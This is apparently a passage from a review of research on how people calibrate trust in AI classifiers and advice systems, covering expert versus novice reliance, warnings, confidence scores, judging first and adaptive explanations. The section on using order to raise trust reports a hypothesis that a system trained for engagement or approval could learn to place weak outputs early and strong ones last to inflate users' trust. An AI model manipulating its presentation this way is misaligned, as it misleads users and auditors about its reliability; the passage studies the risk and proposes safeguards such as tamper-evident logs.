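Low initial trust may not protect people much. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment thought less of advice labelled as AI, but it misled them as much as the same advice attributed to a colleague.

Roser and colleagues measured confidence directly, on a scale from 0 to 9. Experts were more confident than non-experts with or without the AI system, regardless of how well they performed. Doctors can't use their confidence to decide which advice to reject if it doesn't match their accuracy. When experts changed a right answer to a wrong one, their average confidence rose from 3.1 to 5.1, while non-experts' rose from 2.7 to 3.1. The experts' figures come from only ten changes, and neither rise was statistically significant.

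Sometimes people recognise the right answer and follow the wrong advice anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents assigned breast-imaging cases to BI-RADS categories and recommended what to do next. When the AI system's estimate was wrong, residents who had chosen the right category changed their recommendation to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. Legal risk may be one reason. Two readers in the aneurysm experiment said it would make them feel obliged to follow up a finding that the program had flagged, even if they doubted it.

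None of these experiments measured detection, starting trust and confidence together. The radiography study recorded first answers and starting trust but didn't report confidence in those answers. The endoscopy study recorded first answers and confidence but not trust before the first output. The tutoring study comes closest to isolating the role of detection, because its groups performed equally well without advice, but it doesn't separate the effects of starting trust and confidence.

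None of these studies varied when the errors came. Gaube and colleagues put the cases in random order. In the aneurysm experiment, readers saw five correct examples before they began, partly to build their trust, and in the tutoring experiment the first five suggestions in each condition were always correct. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study also started with correct suggestions. These results therefore describe experts who received wrong advice either after correct advice or at unpredictable points. Of the experiments discussed here, only the insect experiment showed experienced people a long run of errors at the start.

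In that situation, an expert's confidence could matter as much as her ability to detect errors. The error-detection formula includes the share of correct outputs that a user mistakes for errors, and a confident expert raises that share each time she wrongly rejects a correct output. Her bad first impression of the classifier may then rest partly on her own mistakes.

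## How can a first encounter be designed to produce accurate trust?

Nourani and colleagues suggested that designers give new users an introductory session with a classifier, state its accuracy and known weaknesses, and start with a mix of correct and wrong examples. Such a session might spare experienced users a long run of early errors and show novices errors they would otherwise miss. The researchers did not test these suggestions, but later experiments have tested related measures, mostly one at a time and often on tasks other than image classification.

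### Examples and stated limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* is the closest test of an introduction. In the study, 418 UK adults used a skin-cancer classifier. All participants learned how the system worked and how accurate it was overall. One group then saw no example predictions, and three groups saw two each. A fifth group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot for the same lesion.

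Participants then judged 15 predictions without learning which were right. The table shows their average trust in the predictions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Introduction | Average trust |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus the effect of small changes to the photograph | 73 |

Learning about the classifier's limits did not make people trust it less. They trusted it 6 points more than people who saw no examples, a difference of about half a standard deviation, and their estimates of its accuracy were also about 6 points higher. But the people who learned about the limits also saw examples, so these differences can't be attributed to learning about the limits alone. When they were compared with people who saw one example of each kind but heard nothing about limits, the difference in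 trust was only 2 points and could easily be due to chance.

Extra trust is an improvement only if people trusted the classifier too little before. In all five groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions participants had seen. The paper also compared trust with five other measures of performance, and the introduction with stated limits significantly changed calibration on only three of the six measures.

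Using confident rather than unconfident predictions as examples made no significant difference. This result does little to test the 2020 proposal, because the examples differed in the classifier's confidence, not in whether it was right. Showing people a confident label and then revealing that it is wrong might have a different effect.

The paper concludes that the cases people encountered mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction for about 3%. Part of this gap arises because calibration here is the distance between trust and performance, and performance differed between the sets. If two people both report trust of 70, but one saw 70% accuracy and the other saw 50%, their calibration errors are 0 and 20 points. The set of cases accounted for only 6% of the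 variation in trust itself.

### How to mix the examples

Suppose a designer introduces a classifier that is right 80% of the time by showing each user 20 examples with the true answers. If the examples are chosen at random for each user, about 96% of users would see 13 to 19 correct predictions, which suggests an accuracy of 65% to 95%. About a third would see five correct predictions in a row at the start. Putting four correct predictions and one wrong one in every block of five would show everyone the right proportion and avoid long runs.

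Showing random examples works less well for a very accurate classifier. If it is right 95% of the time, 20 random examples contain one error on average, and 36% of users would see none. Teaching people what the errors look like would require including more of them, which would make the classifier look worse than it is. A designer could state the accuracy as a number, choose examples that show typical errors, and tell users that errors are overrepresented. These are inferences from probability, and an experiment would be needed to test whether people remember the stated accuracy after seeing so many errors.

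### Warnings about error

The wording of a statement about accuracy may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people judged whether images of tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. A larger proportion of either dark or light cells indicated the disease, depending on the version. Participants classified 60 images with an AI system's suggestions and then 25 without them. The system's errors were either all false alarms or all missed cases.

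In the first experiment, 64 people read that the system was wrong 20% of the time, 52 read that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 received no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but people who read about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the system's characteristic error when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, with 198 participants, a more general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the system's error when working alone.

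Other evidence on wording is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people trusted an AI system less and accepted fewer of its recommendations when they were told either its error rate or its accuracy.

The third experiment, with 243 participants, added a group that received the warning but no suggestions. The warning somewhat reduced errors among people who used the AI system, but they still made more errors than people who worked without the system.

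Participants could check the system's suggestions by looking at the cells, so a warning gave them a reason to do so. A novice can't check insect labels this way. If the classifier is right more than half the time, a novice who responds to the warning by rejecting labels at random will usually discard more correct labels than wrong ones. For novices, a warning probably needs to come with a way to tell which labels are doubtful.

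### Confidence scores that match accuracy

A confidence score can help users judge which labels to trust if it is high mainly when the label is right. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025) asked 130 online participants to check a classifier's labels for pictures of cats and dogs. Participants had 15 seconds to review each page of 15 pictures, about three of them mislabeled, and lost 25 cents for each wrong label they left in place. A green border meant that the classifier's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. For some participants, the confidence scores roughly matched the classifier's accuracy. For others, confidence was high whether or not the label was right.

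Meyers and colleagues then counted themes in participants' written comments. With the better-matched scores, comments that the classifier was accurate when confident were at least four times as common, and comments expressing trust were at least three times as common. Comments about checking every picture were about half as common. One participant kept losing money until they decided to "just focus on the images with the yellow border".

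These are ratios of comment counts, without significance tests, and one person could contribute several comments, so a large ratio may reflect only a few people. But Meyers and colleagues report that the wider study that produced the comments also found better performance with the matched scores. Someone who uses this strategy and checks only yellow borders will miss the errors with green ones, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on one in ten of the labels it gives 90% confidence.

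Anyone can recognise a cat, so the borders mainly helped people decide where to spend their limited time. Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots suggests that confidence scores can also help people who have no other way of judging an answer, at least when they receive feedback.

### A display that makes novices less certain

A display that understates the classifier's confidence may teach novices about their own judgement. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 untrained online participants estimated the probability that white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the true answer each time, then judged another 100 and saw a classifier's prediction after each one. Finally, they judged 180 cells without feedback or the classifier.

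The classifier was about 94% accurate, and participants knew this. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate classifier. A second group saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, and more than 80% of these were below 10% or above 90%. A third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Participants were right about 70% of the time at first, yet almost half of the probabilities they gave were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between that group's stated probabilities and the actual frequency of blasts fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The group did not become better than the others at telling the cells apart, so its members seem to have become less certain in general without learning which cells deserved more doubt.

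This could help at a first encounter, because a novice who knows how often she is wrong has more reason to consult the classifier. But the experiment measured people's unaided judgement, not their trust in the classifier or their use of it. A cautious display might lead novices to reject correct labels, because it makes the classifier look less reliable than it is. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the accurate probabilities available and openly explaining any change made for teaching.

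### Judging before seeing the classifier's answer

A designer can also decide whether users see the classifier's answer for each image before or after forming their own. The insect experiment instead varied the order of correct and wrong predictions across images, and participants always saw the label with the photograph.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under the title *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. Each lay participant classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from a classifier that was right on ten of them. The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in 12 photographs. Some participants answered alone and then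 saw the classifier's answer. Others saw its answer first and then reconsidered the image with that answer hidden.

Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on images that the classifier got right. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the classifier's answer came first, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that also saw explanations written by a language model. The order did not detectably affect final accuracy in either population.

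*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, says the order of presentation "turned out to matter almost as much as who was evaluating it". The preprint's figures support a weaker claim. The definition of deference also includes people who didn't know the answer. Without help, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, about three quarters of them would have misdiagnosed all two or three of the cases on which the classifier gave them bad advice, even if they had ignored it. This can't explain a difference between the two orders, because the researchers assigned people to them at random, but it makes deference a very imprecise measure.

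Judging first may also lead people to reject correct advice. The endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study judged first, and they kept most of their wrong answers even when the AI system's advice was correct. If committing to an answer makes people defend it, the losses from ignoring good advice could cancel the gains from resisting bad advice. That would fit the lack of any difference in final accuracy, but so would judging first having no effect.

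Xu and colleagues also varied what accompanied the classifier's answer. The table shows how lay people's accuracy changed from their unaided answers.

| Display | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Label and explanation from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects were the same for other classifiers, an explanation would help lay people overall only when the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. The insect classifier was right 47.5% of the time, so an explanation would have made it more harmful.

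### Withholding some advice

People who consider themselves experts may take advice more seriously if they receive less of it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the system had been right.

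The system advised one group on every decision. The other group read that the system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers compared how often the two groups switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
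|---|---|---|
| People who rated their expertise highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the two groups of users (p = 0.016 with statistical controls). The small fall among people with lower self-rated expertise was not significant on its own. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people get tired of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement, and that withholding some of the advice relieves them.

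People in the comparison group may have become less receptive because some of the advice was unhelpful, not because they received more of it. Each decision had two equally good options, and on two of the first six decisions, the system recommended the other good option to anyone in this group who had already chosen one.

Higher acceptance also doesn't mean that trust is calibrated. The advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether withholding some of it would also make confident users accept more errors. The system withheld advice at random, whereas a classifier that withheld its least certain labels would be more accurate on the labels it did show. That could justifiably improve a first impression, but whether it would do so for image classifiers is a guess.

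### Responding to the user's current trust

The measures so far treat all users, or all users within a group, alike. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) changed what people saw according to how much they trusted the system at that moment. Lay people with degrees answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI system's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

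Doctors' trust predicted what they did next. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust was below 5, the adaptive version added an explanation supporting the system's answer, which reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the version of the system. When trust was above 8, an explanation of why the answer might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. A ten-second pause before the final choice also reduced over-reliance among lay people with high trust. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

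Always showing explanations worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. But each version had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people. The comparisons at moments of low trust are also weaker evidence than a simple randomized experiment, because explanations could change later trust ratings, so the people with low trust in one group may have differed from those in the other.

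This approach might help an expert whose trust has collapsed after a run of early errors, by giving her a reason to reconsider a label she would otherwise dismiss. It would need frequent trust ratings, since Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from behaviour. It also assumes that low trust is a problem, but if the classifier is poor, a supporting explanation could lead the user to abandon a correct opinion.

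### Using order to raise trust

Anyone who can design a first encounter to make trust accurate can also design it simply to increase trust. Freel and colleagues worry that a system could place its weaker outputs early and its most accurate ones last, so that users leave with a good impression. They add that a program trained to maximise engagement or approval might learn this ordering without anyone intending it.

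They present this as a hypothesis but did not test it. Their evidence that late errors do more damage is weak, and experienced users' accuracy estimates in the insect experiment suggest that early errors do more. It is therefore unclear which order would work best for a manipulator, even though order alone can change perceived accuracy.

A company that sells a classifier controls the demonstration, the tutorial and the trial cases, but not the photographs that customers take later. Researchers have used the same control to start some of the experiments on radiologists with correct suggestions. A seller could also leave out the errors entirely, which would probably inflate trust more than reordering them.

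Freel and colleagues list six design patterns that might deserve scrutiny, including showing outputs out of chronological order, ending with messages of high confidence and hiding past errors. They recommend chronological logs that nobody can alter without detection. They also argue that regulators should consider how a system presents its outputs as well as its field of use, because even a system classed as low-risk could distort trust through its presentation.

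Logs would help an auditor more than a new user, who is unlikely to read them. A running count of correct and wrong predictions on a representative set of images might be more useful to a new user, since the total doesn't depend on the order in which the images appear. This is also untested, and a seller could still choose a set of easy images.

### Matching the design to the user

No experiment described here has tested the same introductions to an image classifier on both novices and trained users, so the following recommendations are inferences from separate findings.

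Novices mainly need help seeing the classifier's errors. An introductory session should give the true answer after each example, because this feedback can substitute for knowledge they lack. It should also teach them a sign of likely error that they can recognize once the feedback stops. For example, they can use a warning that the classifier is unreliable on blurred photographs, because anyone can see blur, but a warning about plant bugs won't help if they can't tell which insects are plant bugs.

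One solution is to attach the warning to the label instead of the picture. If the classifier is wrong 40% of the time when it outputs "Brown argus butterfly", the screen can show that figure whenever the label appears, and users can act on it without knowing anything about butterflies. A confidence score that closely matches the classifier's actual accuracy works the same way. Making novices judge first seems less useful when they would be guessing, and fluent explanations are risky for them unless the classifier is fairly accurate.

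Experts can find many errors themselves, so their introduction should keep them from judging the whole system by an unlucky or badly chosen run of errors. A balanced mix of examples, with the classifier's accuracy stated for each kind of image, would show them where it might add to their own knowledge. Judging each image before seeing the classifier's label would keep their reading independent, but they would also need to learn the true answers, or they may count their own mistakes against the classifier. Withholding uncertain labels may keep them receptive, although the finance experiment measured how expert people felt they were, not how much they knew.

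These measures make sense for experts only if the classifier can help them. The insect classifier probably couldn't help a trained entomologist, and in such cases a good introduction should let experts find that out sooner.
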